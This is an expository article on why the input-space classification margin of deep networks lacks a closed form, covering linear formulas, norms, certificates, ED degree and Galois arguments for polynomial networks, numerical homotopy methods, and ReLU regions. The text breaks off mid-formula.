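# Why the classification margin of a deep network has no closed form, and how it is estimated

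## What the margin is and when a formula gives it

The classification margin of an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters a classifier's decision. If a program labels a photograph "whale", the photograph's margin is the size of the smallest change to its pixels that would produce a different label, such as "turtle". A large margin protects the label from noise and tampering, because no change smaller than the margin can flip it. For some families of classifier, theory also links large margins to good performance on data outside the training set.

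For a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, the margin has a short formula. Deep networks have no such formula in general, so people approximate the margin, bound it, or compute it exactly, which takes a long time.

### Scores, layers and the decision boundary

A classifier takes an input x, a list of n numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, and computes a raw score, usually called a logit, for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. With only two classes, the difference between the scores gives a single number f(x), which is positive for one class and negative for the other. The logit gap is the difference between the predicted class's score and that of any one other class.

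A deep network computes its scores in layers. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, write each layer as φ(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the network is a composition of these functions. The most common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Many networks end with a softmax, which converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so leaving it out changes neither the labels nor the margin.

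A very small network can compute the score f(x,y) = x²/4 + y² − 1. Its hidden layer has two units, which square x and y, and its output layer multiplies the squares by 1/4 and 1, adds them and subtracts 1. Squaring is an unusual activation, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The score is negative inside an ellipse and positive outside it. At the input (1,0) it is −3/4.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Here it is the ellipse. In a network with many inputs it is a surface, usually curved or made of many flat pieces, with one dimension fewer than the input space.

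### The definition, and why it needs an infimum

The survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) defines the margin of an input x for a two-class classifier as the minimum of ‖z‖ over all changes z for which f(x)·f(x + z) < 0. The product is negative exactly when the two scores have opposite signs, which means that the predicted label has changed. The definition doesn't use the true label, so a misclassified input also has a margin.

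The symbol ‖z‖ stands for a norm, which measures the size of a change z. The 2-norm is ordinary straight-line length. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes in all the coordinates. The max-norm, or ∞-norm, is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. All three are p-norms. To compute a p-norm, we raise the absolute changes to the power p, add them, and take the p-th root. The max-norm is the limit as p grows.

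Strictly speaking, the margin is an infimum rather than a minimum. Suppose the boundary lies at distance 4 from x. A change of length exactly 4 can bring the score to zero, but the product is then zero, not negative, so the sign has not flipped. A change slightly longer than 4, such as 4.001 or 4.0001, can flip it. The lengths that work therefore have no smallest member, but they do have an infimum, the largest number that none of them falls below, which is 4. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) uses an infimum in its definition for this reason or a similar one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) keeps the minimum, writes ≤ in place of <, and adds a footnote assuming that a point exactly on the boundary counts as flipped.

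The two conventions nearly always agree, but they differ when the score touches zero without crossing it. For example, the score f(x) = (x − 1)²(3 − x) is 3 at the input x = 0. It falls to zero at x = 1, rises again, and turns negative only beyond x = 3. The margin at this input is 1 with ≤, but with < and an infimum it is 3, the distance at which the label changes.

With more than two classes, an input x has one predicted class c and several rivals. The distance to each rival j is the size of the smallest change to x that makes j's score equal to c's, and the margin is the smallest of these distances. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) defines the boundary between two classes as every input where their scores tie. At some of those inputs a third class scores higher than both, so the tie has no effect on the label. Such ties cannot determine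 the margin, because c scores higher than every rival at all inputs closer to x than the smallest distance, so the nearest tie must be for the highest score.

This margin is defined for a single input, so the survey calls it the instance-specific margin. Authors also use "margin" for a summary over a whole data set, traditionally the minimum over the training points. Fawzi and colleagues use the average instead, and the minimum and the average can rank two classifiers differently.

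### The linear formula

A linear two-class classifier has the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and the dot means "multiply coordinate by coordinate and add". Adding z to x changes the score by w·z. The result lies on the boundary when w·z = −f(x), and the margin is the size of the smallest z that satisfies this equation.

How much score can a change of a given size buy? The answer is the dual norm of w: the largest value of w·v over all vectors v whose p-norm is at most 1. It turns out to be another member of the same family, the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The 2-norm is therefore its own dual, and the 1-norm and the max-norm are dual to each other. Hölder's inequality puts this as |w·z| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖z‖_p. Any z that reaches the boundary has |w·z| = |f(x)|, so its size is at least |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q. Some z always achieves that bound, because some v achieves the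 maximum in the definition of the dual norm and one can scale it to the right length. Hence

margin = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

Elsayed and colleagues give essentially this proof in an appendix. The resulting formula is a closed form, meaning an explicit expression in standard operations that one can evaluate directly, without a search or an exponentially long list of cases.

For f(x,y) = 3x + 4y − 5, the score at the point (3,4) is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and the weights are (3,4).

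| Distance measured in | Dual norm of (3,4) | Margin | A smallest change | Boundary point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 20/5 = 4 | (−2.4, −3.2) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| max-norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (−20/7, −20/7) | (1/7, 8/7) |
| 1-norm | max(3, 4) = 4 | 20/4 = 5 | (0, −5) | (3, −1) |

The smallest change that reaches the boundary depends on the norm. In the 2-norm, it is along w. In the max-norm, it moves every coordinate by the same amount, because only the largest movement counts. In the 1-norm, it moves only the coordinate with the largest weight. A margin is therefore hard to interpret without its norm, and a formula with the wrong norm in the denominator is wrong. Guo and Zhang print the linear formula with a plain ‖w‖, which is harmless for the 2-norm, but a reader who used the max-norm for both the distance and ‖w‖ would get 5 here instead of 20/7.

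The derivation also assumes that the input can move anywhere, but pixels cannot be darker than black. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) allows for this by requiring the changed input to stay inside a permitted set. Such a restriction can raise the margin but cannot lower it. If both coordinates in the example must stay at or above zero, the boundary point (3, −1) is not allowed. The smallest change in the 1-norm then takes y from 4 to 0 and x from 3 to 5/3, a total change of 16/3, or about 5.33.

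For several classes with linear scores, the formula applies to each rival in turn, using the difference between the two classes' scores and the difference between their weight vectors. The inputs with a given label fill a polyhedron, and the margin is the distance to its nearest face (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015, *DeepFool*). That face may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose one rival trails by 2 points and its weights differ from the winner's by a vector of length 1, while another trails by 3 points with a difference of length 3. The distances are 2 and 1, so the boundary with the third-place class is nearer. Bastani and colleagues check only the second-place class to save time, and accept that their estimate of the margin may be too large.

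The formula works because w is the same everywhere. The score falls at a constant rate on the way to the boundary, so its value and slope at x determine the distance to the boundary. A composition of linear layers is also linear, so the formula still applies, using the product of the weight matrices. With activations between the layers, the slope may differ between x and points closer to the boundary.

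### Margins measured elsewhere in the network

The word "margin" has two other uses in the literature on deep networks. The output margin is the gap between the score of one class and the highest score among the others. The hidden-layer margin is a distance to the boundary measured among the activations of an intermediate layer instead of among the inputs. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, complains that authors use the word for all three interchangeably. Only the output margin is easy to compute, because it takes one run of the network. The boundary is usually still non-convex and high-dimensional in the space of a hidden layer's activations, so researchers consider a precise measurement intractable there too and usually use a linear approximation. This approximation is exact only when every step after the layer is linear.

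For the ellipse network at (1,0), the output margin is the size of the score, 0.75. The hidden layer squares each coordinate, which leaves (1,0) unchanged, and the score is linear in those squares with weights (1/4, 1), so the linear formula gives a hidden-layer margin of 0.75/√(17/16), about 0.728. The input margin is √(2/3), about 0.816. The three margins happen to be close in this example. Doubling the weights and the constant in the output layer raises the output margin to 1.5 without changing any input's label. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to output margins in general in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*. Hidden-layer margins have the same weakness. Multiplying the hidden activations by ten and dividing the output weights by ten raises the hidden-layer margin to 7.28, but the network still computes the same function. Mouton describes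 this rescaling and concludes that comparing hidden-layer margins between models requires some form of normalization.

Neither manipulation changes the input margin, because it depends only on which inputs get which labels. The input margin is also the relevant one for tampering, because a person who alters a photograph edits pixels, not activations. From here on, "margin" alone means the input margin.

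The spaces are easy to confuse in the case of support vector machines. A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to maximize its smallest margin over the training points. The kernel version first maps each input x to a feature vector φ(x), often in a very high-dimensional space, and separates the classes there with a flat boundary: f(x) = ω·φ(x) + f₀. (A kernel function gives the dot products between feature vectors without computing the vectors themselves.) In feature space, the distance from φ(x) to the boundary is exactly |f(x)| / ‖ω‖. Elsayed and colleagues must mean this feature-space margin when they contrast deep networks with kernel machines, "where the margin has an analytical form".

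This formula does not apply in the input space. Akaho (2018), in *Maximing the Margin in the Input Space*, observes that the boundary, which is flat in feature space, becomes a complex curved surface in the input space, that the distance to it "cannot be obtained in an explicit form", and that the nearest point on it may not be unique. A kernel machine with a large margin in feature space can have a very small one in the input space, because the two spaces measure distance differently.

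The ellipse shows both of Akaho's difficulties if we treat it as the boundary of a kernel machine with the feature map φ(x,y) = (x², y²). In feature space, the boundary point nearest to φ(1,0) is about (1.18, 0.71). It comes from the input (1.08, 0.84), which is 0.844 from (1,0) in input space. Two other boundary points, (4/3, √5/3) and (4/3, −√5/3), are closer in input space, both at a distance of 0.816. The nearest boundary point in feature space is therefore not the nearest in input space, where two points are equally near. For kernel machines with the Gaussian kernel, Hein and Andriushchenko derived only a lower bound on the margin, which they describe as not very tight.

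### Bounds from above and below

Much of the interest in the margin comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier mislabels them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label, so its size is the margin. Others use the term more loosely. Burfitt and colleagues, for example, define an adversarial example at distance ε as any differently labelled point no further than ε from the original. The looser definition is more practical because a search can find an input with a different label without establishing whether a smaller change would also have worked.

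Such an input still gives an upper bound on the margin, because the margin cannot exceed the distance to any input with a different label. On the ellipse network, the point (1, 0.9) has a score of 0.25 + 0.81 − 1 = 0.06, which is positive, whereas (1, 0) has a negative score. The points are 0.9 apart, so the margin at (1, 0) is at most 0.9.

A lower bound on the margin requires a proof, called a certificate, that the label is the same at every point within some radius r of the input. The margin is then at least r. For the ellipse, with r = 0.5, every point in this ball has x between 0.5 and 1.5 and y between −0.5 and 0.5, so the score is at most 2.25/4 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.1875. Since the score never reaches zero in the ball, the margin is at least 0.5. The argument is crude because it replaces the round ball with the square that encloses it, but the conclusion is certain. Together, the two bounds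 put the margin between 0.5 and 0.9 without requiring a calculation of its actual value, 0.816.

One evaluation of the network can confirm an upper bound on the margin, but a lower bound is a claim about infinitely many points, so no number of trials that leave the classification unchanged can prove it. A search that finds no adversarial example may just have been a poor search. Bastani and colleagues found a case of this with a network for reading handwritten digits. They retrained it on adversarial examples from an existing search method, and it then appeared more robust when measured with that method, but not when measured with their own more accurate one.

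Guo and Zhang recommend using certificates and adversarial examples together to estimate the range in which the margin lies, and they call an accurate approximation for deep networks an open problem. They are more doubtful about an exact expression, writing that deriving one is "very challenging, if not impossible" because of the networks' layered structure and the complexity of the nonlinearity. This is their opinion, and they offer no proof. It also treats two questions as one, although they can have different answers. The first is whether a formula exists, and the second is whether a computer can find the value efficiently, with or without a formula. People routinely compute roots of polynomials to many decimal places where no general formula for the roots exists, and a formula with exponentially many cases would be of little use.

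## Evidence from algebra: why the distance equations have no general solution formula

Networks whose activations are powers, such as squaring or cubing, are the easiest case in which to settle whether the margin has a formula. Every score in such a network is a polynomial in the inputs, so the nearest boundary point solves a system of polynomial equations. Mathematicians have known for about two centuries that some polynomial equations have no solution formula, and a cubing network with two inputs and four hidden units is enough to produce one.

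*Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies this family in detail. Practitioners rarely use such networks, but their layers are ordinary except for the activation, φ(t) = tᵈ, where d is a fixed whole number.

### The equations for the nearest boundary point

Call the input u, and let x be a boundary point at the smallest straight-line distance from it. A small step along the boundary cannot bring x closer to u, so the line from u to x must meet the boundary at a right angle. The gradient ∇f(x), which is the vector of partial derivatives of the score, also stands at a right angle to the boundary. The two vectors are therefore parallel, which gives

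x − u + λ∇f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 0

for some number λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. With n inputs, these are n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns.

The solutions are the critical points of the distance. The nearest boundary point is one of them, but so is the farthest point, if the boundary has one, and so is any point whose distance is the smallest or largest only among its neighbours. To get the margin, one finds all the real critical points and takes the smallest distance. (Where the boundary crosses itself or has a sharp point, the gradient can be zero, and such points need a separate check.)

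For a linear score, the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere. The first equation gives x = u − λw, and the second gives λ = f(u)/‖w‖². The distance is therefore |f(u)|/‖w‖, the same linear formula as before. With several classes, one solves the equations for each rival class and takes the smallest distance.

### A squaring network: the ellipse

For f(x,y) = x²/4 + y² − 1 and the input (1,0), the gradient is (x/2, 2y), and the equations are

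x − 1 + λx/2 = 0, y + 2λy = 0, x²/4 + y² = 1.

The middle equation is y(1 + 2λ) = 0, so either y = 0 or λ = −1/2. If y = 0, the ellipse equation gives x = 2 or x = −2. If λ = −1/2, the first equation becomes 3x/4 = 1, so x = 4/3, and the ellipse equation gives y² = 5/9.

| Critical point | λ | Distance from (1,0) | Compared with other points of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4/3, √5/3) | −1/2 | √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 | nearest |
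| (4/3, −√5/3) | −1/2 | √(2/3) ≈ 0.816 | nearest |
| (2, 0) | −1 | 1 | farther than its neighbours |
| (−2, 0) | −3 | 3 | farthest |

The margin is √(2/3). The point (2,0) lies straight ahead of the input along the axis, but every boundary point close to it is nearer to the input.

Moving the input along the x-axis changes which critical point is nearest. For an input (p,0) inside the ellipse, the same steps give a pair of critical points with x = 4p/3 and y² = 1 − 4p²/9, both at distance √(1 − p²/3). When p exceeds 3/2, y² is negative (about −0.14 at p = 1.6, for example), so the pair is no longer real. The nearest point is then (2,0), and the margin is 2 − p. Even for inputs on the x-axis, the formula needs two cases, and it switches between them where the pair of solutions changes from real to complex.

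An input (p,q) off the axis requires more work. Solving the first two equations for the coordinates gives x = 2p/(2 + λ) and y = q/(1 + 2λ). Putting these into the equation of the ellipse leaves one equation in λ:

p²/(2 + λ)² + q²/(1 + 2λ)² = 1.

Multiplying out the denominators turns it into a polynomial equation of degree four, a quartic. Quartics have a solution formula, found in the sixteenth century, that uses only arithmetic, square roots and cube roots. The formula is long, and MathPages' *Normals From A Point To An Ellipse* instead recommends Newton's method, a numerical procedure that improves a guess step by step. It adds that care is needed to reach the right root, because the quartic can have four real roots. The same reduction to a quartic works for every network with two inputs and one layer of squaring units, so the distance equations for these networks also have a solution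 formula.

### A cubing network: no formula in radicals

The score f(x,y) = x³ − y has the boundary y = x³. At the input (1,0) the score is 1. The expression seems to need a direct connection from y to the output, but cubing units can reproduce y on their own:

y = [(y + 1)³ + (y − 1)³ − 2y³]/6.

A network therefore computes f exactly if its four hidden units cube x, y + 1, y − 1 and y, with output weights 1, −1/6, −1/6 and 1/3.

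The gradient of f is (3x², −1), so the equations for the nearest point are x − 1 + 3λx² = 0 and y − λ = 0, together with y = x³. The second and third give λ = x³, and the first becomes

3x⁵ + x − 1 = 0.

The left side always increases with x, so the equation has one real solution, about 0.6505, and that solution is the nearest point. The other four solutions are complex.

A formula in radicals is an expression built from whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking roots of any order. To show that x has no such formula, we can substitute t = 1/x, which gives t⁵ − t⁴ − 3 = 0. x has a formula in radicals exactly when t does.

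The proof first needs the fact that this polynomial is irreducible: it is not a product of two polynomials of lower degree with rational coefficients. If it were, the factors could have whole-number coefficients, and they would survive when one replaces every coefficient by its remainder on division by a prime. Modulo 2 the polynomial is

t⁵ + t⁴ + 1 = (t² + t + 1)(t³ + t + 1),

and neither factor splits further. Any factorization over the rationals would therefore have to consist of degrees 2 and 3. Modulo 5 the polynomial is

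(t + 1)(t⁴ + 3t³ + 2t² + 3t + 2),

and again neither factor splits further, so the degrees would have to be 1 and 4. Since these requirements contradict each other, no factorization exists.

The Galois group of a polynomial consists of the permutations of its roots that preserve every algebraic relation with rational coefficients among them. Each root extraction in a formula corresponds to a layer of this group in which the order in which permutations are applied makes no difference. A formula in radicals exists only if the whole group breaks up into such layers. The group S₅, which contains all 120 permutations of five objects, does not, because 60 of them form a block that cannot be broken up further and in which order does matter.

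The Galois group here is all of S₅. By a theorem of Dedekind, the factorization modulo 2 shows that the group contains a permutation that swaps two roots and cycles the other three. Applying that permutation three times swaps the two roots and leaves the other three in place. Because the polynomial is irreducible and has degree five, the group also contains a permutation that cycles all five roots. A swap and a five-cycle generate all 120 permutations of the roots, so neither t nor x has a formula in radicals.

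The margin might conceivably have a formula even though the nearest point has none. It doesn't. Call the margin δ, so that δ² = (x − 1)² + x⁶. The equation for x gives x⁶ = (x − x²)/3, and so δ² = (2x² − 5x + 3)/3. Solving this quadratic for x gives

x = (5 − √(1 + 24δ²))/4,

so any formula in radicals for δ would immediately yield one for x. The margin, about 0.445, therefore has no formula in radicals either.

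A single input is enough to rule out a general formula. Suppose an expression in radicals gave the margin of any cubing network at any input, in terms of the weights and the input. Substituting the four units above and the point (1,0) would give an expression in radicals for δ, which has none. Splitting the formula into cases would not help, since one of the cases would have to cover this input. The same argument applies to larger networks, because adding input coordinates that do not affect the output, or hidden units with an output weight of zero, does not change the margin.

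How much this proves depends on what counts as a formula. Charles Hermite solved the general quintic in 1858 with elliptic functions, which the usual notion of a closed form excludes. The result also depends on the norm. In the max-norm, the shortest move from (1,0) to the curve y = x³ lowers x and raises y by the same amount s, so (1 − s)³ = s. This cubic has a solution in radicals, s ≈ 0.318. In the 1-norm the margin is 1 − 2/(3√3), about 0.615. Of the three norms, only the Euclidean gives a margin without a formula in this example. For boundaries with higher powers, the margin usually lacks a formula in the other norms too. Sturmfels (2021), in *Beyond Linear Algebra*, works out the degrees of the equations for norms like these, and they also grow with the degree of the boundary.

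The root can still be computed numerically without a formula. Starting from x = 1, Newton's method applied to 3x⁵ + x − 1 gives 0.8125, 0.696, 0.655, 0.6506 and, at the fifth step, 0.6505. A few more steps would give the root to a computer's usual precision.

### Counting critical points: the ED degree

*The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety* (Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues, 2013) provides a measure for studying how the difficulty grows with the size of the network, which two examples do not reveal. The Euclidean distance degree, or ED degree, of an algebraic set is the number of complex critical points of the squared distance from a generic point to that set, excluding points where the set is singular. A generic point is one outside some exceptional set of points that satisfy an extra polynomial equation, and a point picked at random is generic with probability one.

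The total number of real and complex solutions is the same for all generic inputs. On the ellipse, the input (1,0) has four real critical points, while (1.6,0) has two real and two complex ones.

A flat boundary has ED degree 1, which is why the linear formula is short. A circle has ED degree 2. Its critical points lie where the line through the input and the centre cuts the circle, and the margin is the difference between the radius and the input's distance from the centre. A parabola has ED degree 3, and an ellipse or a hyperbola has 4. The curve y = x³ has 5, although a generic cubic plane curve has 9.

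For a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of h units and the activation tᵈ, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the ED degree of the boundary between two classes is

d · [1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)ᵐ⁻¹], where m is the smaller of n and h,

provided the weights are generic. The smaller number matters because a layer with fewer units than inputs responds only to h directions in the input space. In all the other directions the boundary extends unchanged, so the nearest point keeps the input's own coordinates there and the problem has only h dimensions. For squaring units the formula reduces to 2m. For cubing units it gives 9, 21 and 45 when m is 2, 3 and 4, roughly doubling with each step.

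With s hidden layers the scores have degree D = dˢ. If every hidden layer has at least n units and the weights are generic, the ED degree is

D · [1 + (D − 1) + (D − 1)² + … + (D − 1)ⁿ⁻¹].

Draisma and colleagues had already shown that the ED degree of a boundary given by a single polynomial of degree D cannot exceed this number. To show that wide networks attain it, Alexandr and colleagues choose weights that send each input through its own chain of units, so that the last hidden layer contains the D-th power of each input. A suitable weighted sum of those powers has an ED degree equal to the bound. Generic weights give the largest ED degree an architecture can reach, so they attain the bound as well.

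A network that classifies 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits has 784 inputs. If the network is wide and has one squaring layer, its ED degree is 2 × 784 = 1,568. With two squaring layers, D is 4, the sum in brackets is (3⁷⁸⁴ − 1)/2, and the ED degree is about 2 × 10³⁷⁴. With a single cubing layer, the ED degree is about 3 × 10²³⁶.

The ED degree depends strongly on the width of the later layers. If the first hidden layer is wide but every later one has a single unit, the boundary splits into dˢ⁻¹ separate surfaces, each no more complicated than the boundary of a network with one hidden layer. The ED degree is then only D · [1 + (d − 1) + … + (d − 1)ⁿ⁻¹], which is 3,136 for two squaring layers and 784 inputs. No formula is known for widths between the two extremes, so Alexandr and colleagues computed some small cases numerically.

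| Inputs | Units in the hidden layers | Power d | Formula for later layers of one unit | Computed ED degree | Formula for wide layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 12 | 36 | 52 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 63 | 333 | 657 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2 | 16 | 64 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 2 | 16 | 128 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 2 | 20 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 24 | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 24 | 328 | 456 |

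A second unit in the later layers raises the count to several times the one-unit value. Another computed case has three inputs, cubing units, and hidden layers of 2 and then 3 units. Its ED degree is 81, the same value the wide formula gives for two inputs. This is expected because the first layer responds to only two directions.

### What a large ED degree implies

The coordinates of the critical points satisfy polynomial equations whose degree is typically the ED degree, so a large ED degree makes a formula in radicals unlikely but does not rule one out. Duff (2025), in *A Galois-Theoretic Complexity Measure for Solving Systems of Algebraic Equations*, gives the example of the surface z⁴ = (x² + y²)³, which has ED degree 8. The surface is symmetric under rotation about the z-axis, so the nearest point lies in the plane through that axis and the input. This plane cuts the surface in two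 curves, each with ED degree 4. Finding the curves requires a square root, and finding the nearest points on them requires solving quartics, so the whole problem can be solved in radicals.

The same thing can happen in a network. One example in Alexandr and colleagues has two inputs and three squaring layers, the last two with a single unit each, and its ED degree is 16. The last two layers only square a number, rescale it and square it again, so nested square roots undo them. This leaves four conics, such as ellipses or hyperbolas, and each leads to a quartic. The margin of this network therefore has a formula in radicals, though it would be long, whereas the cubic example with ED degree 5 has no such formula.

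Duff proposes a finer measure, the Galois width, that separates such cases. Suppose a number is computed in steps, each of which solves one polynomial equation whose coefficients come from the earlier steps. The Galois width is the smallest d for which the number can be computed using only equations of degree at most d. A quartic has width at most 3, because it can be reduced to a cubic and some square roots. An equation of degree n ≥ 5 whose Galois group contains all permutations has width n, so splitting it into steps does not lower the highest degree needed. The width of the cubic example is 5. Duff also proves, under mild conditions, that the width of a general problem is at least that of any of its instances with rational data, which extends the argument from a single input to the whole family.

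The large numbers also depend on the weights being generic. Random weights are generic with probability one, but design or training can produce structure that random weights lack. Alexandr and colleagues trained a small squaring network on the XOR problem, in which the correct label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign. Adding a penalty during training pushed the network's boundary towards a pair of crossing lines and lowered the ED degree from 4 to 2. Training can therefore make the margin problem easier, at least in two dimensions.

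Some architectures constrain the decision boundary whatever their weights, which can lower its ED degree. Lightning self-attention is a simplified version of the attention layer in language models. It omits the softmax, so its outputs are cubic polynomials in its inputs. With ten inputs, a generic cubic boundary has an ED degree of 3,069. The attention layers that Alexandr and colleagues examined had ED degrees from 7 to 1,155, depending on how the ten inputs were divided into positions and features and on the sizes of the weight matrices. The formulas for fully connected networks are therefore of little use for attention layers, though the ED degrees computed for attention also rise steeply as the matrices grow.

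### Real critical points

Only real critical points can be the nearest point on the boundary, and there are usually far fewer of them than the ED degree. Sturmfels gives the example of a plane curve of degree four with ED degree 16. For the inputs shown, it has 8, 10 or 12 real critical points.

Alexandr and colleagues calculated the expected number of real critical points for networks with random weights and one hidden layer, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. With one input and the activation tᵈ, the expected number is exactly d/√(2d − 1). For d = 50, this means that about 5 of the 50 complex critical points are real on average. With n inputs, the expected number grows no faster than a constant times dⁿᐟ², whereas the complex count grows like dⁿ. The constant depends on n and on the input, so the result limits growth in d for a fixed number of inputs but does not show what happens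 as inputs are added. It also does not cover deep networks or trained weights.

Having few real solutions would help a method that could find them directly, but it does not help with formulas, because the real and complex solutions are roots of the same polynomial and its Galois group permutes them all. In the cubic example, only one of the five critical points is real, and it has no formula.

### Finding every solution numerically

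Newton's method finds one solution at a time, so it may miss the nearest point. Homotopy continuation avoids this by finding all the complex solutions. It starts from an easier system with known solutions and gradually deforms it into the system of interest, following each solution as it moves.

For 3x⁵ + x − 1 = 0, a suitable start is x⁵ − 1 = 0, whose five solutions lie evenly spaced on a circle in the complex plane. The method solves

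γ(1 − t)(x⁵ − 1) + t(3x⁵ + x − 1) = 0

as t goes from 0 to 1. At each small increase of t it predicts where a solution will go from its current direction of movement, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method. The number γ is a random complex number, which keeps the paths from colliding with probability one. At t = 1, one path arrives at 0.6505 and the other four at complex solutions. For a network, the procedure is the same with n + 1 unknowns. The program discards the complex endpoints and takes the shortest distance among the real ones.

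Alexandr and colleagues tested this on networks with eight inputs, two classes, hidden layers of 6 or 10 units, and squaring or cubing activations. They trained each network so that, for ten of its inputs, a differently labelled point lay just inside a radius of 0.2 or 0.5. The method should never certify such an input at that radius, and it certified none of the 80. For another 80 inputs without a planted point, it found a differently labelled point within the radius in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the network. Checking one input took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds with squaring units and 4.5 to 5.8 seconds with cubing units. The test checked for false certificates, which matter most for safety, but not whether the computed margins were accurate to many digits.

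The paper calls this exact certification, and in theory the method does find every isolated solution. But *Certifying Galois/monodromy Actions via Homotopy Graphs* (Duff and Lee, 2026) points out that with ordinary rounded arithmetic, a program can jump from one path to another nearby. It may then reach the same solution twice and miss the one closest to the input, which would make the reported margin too large. Duff and Lee prevent jumps with interval arithmetic, which encloses each path in a region that provably contains no other solution but requires much smaller steps. The endpoints can also be checked afterwards. If the program can prove that it has as many distinct solutions as the ED degree allows, none is missing.

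The number of critical points limits which problems can be solved in practice. Sturmfels reports that a laptop computation found all 49,872 critical points for a nearest-point problem with seven variables in about 14 minutes, and proved that the list was correct and complete. Sturmfels considers such computations fast and reliable up to an ED degree of about 50,000, although special structure can extend this range. A wide network with two squaring layers has an ED degree of 39,364 with nine inputs and 118,096 with ten, so listing the critical points is infeasible with 784 inputs.

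With one squaring layer, the margin is easy to compute even for 784 inputs, although no general formula for it is known. After a rotation of the coordinates, each coordinate of a critical point becomes a simple fraction in λ, as on the ellipse. The 785 equations then reduce to one equation in λ, of degree at most 1,568, which a computer can solve numerically. With two layers, there are far too many critical points to list, but a faster method of finding the nearest one may still exist.

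### Activations that are not polynomials

The theory requires polynomial equations, and many networks have activations such as the sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), or the closely related hyperbolic tangent, tanh. For the score σ(x) − y and the input (0,0), the nearest boundary point satisfies

x + σ(x)²(1 − σ(x)) = 0.

The unknown appears both inside and outside an exponential, so this equation is transcendental, not polynomial. It has no degree, the boundary has no ED degree, and the Galois argument above does not apply. The solution, x ≈ −0.117, is still easy to compute with Newton's method.

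For sigmoid networks, it is not known whether an algorithm can always decide exactly if the margin exceeds a given number, which is a more basic question than whether a formula exists. Such an algorithm does exist for polynomial networks with rational weights. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison, and "the margin is at least r" is such a statement when r is rational. Tarski also asked whether this remains true when the statements can include the exponential function. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that this question, still open when they wrote, is equivalent to whether an algorithm can settle every exact verification problem for networks with sigmoid, tanh and similar units.

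The difficulty comes from requiring exact answers for networks of any depth. *Verisig* (2018) proves that questions about which outputs a sigmoid network can reach are decidable when the network has one hidden layer and its weights meet mild conditions. For deeper networks, these questions become decidable if one accepts a small tolerance in the constraints.

ReLU networks raise neither problem because their boundaries consist of flat pieces, each with ED degree 1. Computing their margin is still difficult because of the number of pieces.

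## Evidence from complexity theory: what the exact margin of a ReLU network costs

The boundary of a ReLU network consists of finitely many flat pieces, so its margin can be written exactly as the distance to the nearest piece. But this expression has a term for each piece, and a large network can have more pieces than any computer could list. Complexity theory addresses whether another method could find the margin without listing every piece.

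### An exact expression with one term per region

The network f(x,y) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) has two hidden units, each active only where its input is positive. The lines x = 0 and y = 0 therefore divide the plane into four linear regions, each with a different set of active units. Within each region, the score f is a linear function plus a constant.

| Active units | Region | Score | Piece of boundary | Distance from (−1, −0.5) | Distance from (0.2, 0.2) |
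|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 1 | none | – | – |
| first | x ≥ 0, y ≤ 0 | 1 − x | x = 1, y ≤ 0 | 2 | 0.825 |
| second | x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 | 1 − y | y = 1, x ≤ 0 | 1.5 | 0.825 |
| both | x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | 1 − x − y | segment from (1,0) to (0,1) | 1.768 | 0.424 |

At (−1, −0.5) the gradient is zero, so the linear formula would divide by zero. The margin there is 1.5, the smallest of the three distances. At (0.2, 0.2) the score is 0.6 and the gradient is (−1, −1). The linear formula gives 0.6/√2 ≈ 0.424, which is correct because the nearest boundary point, (0.5, 0.5), is in the same region as the input. At (−0.1, 0.4) the formula gives 0.6, the distance to the line y = 1, but the slanted segment in the neighbouring region is closer, at 0.7/√2 ≈ 0.495.

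For any ReLU network and any input u, if a tie counts as a change of label, the margin is

the minimum, over all regions R, of the distance from u to {x in R : a_R·x + b_R = 0},

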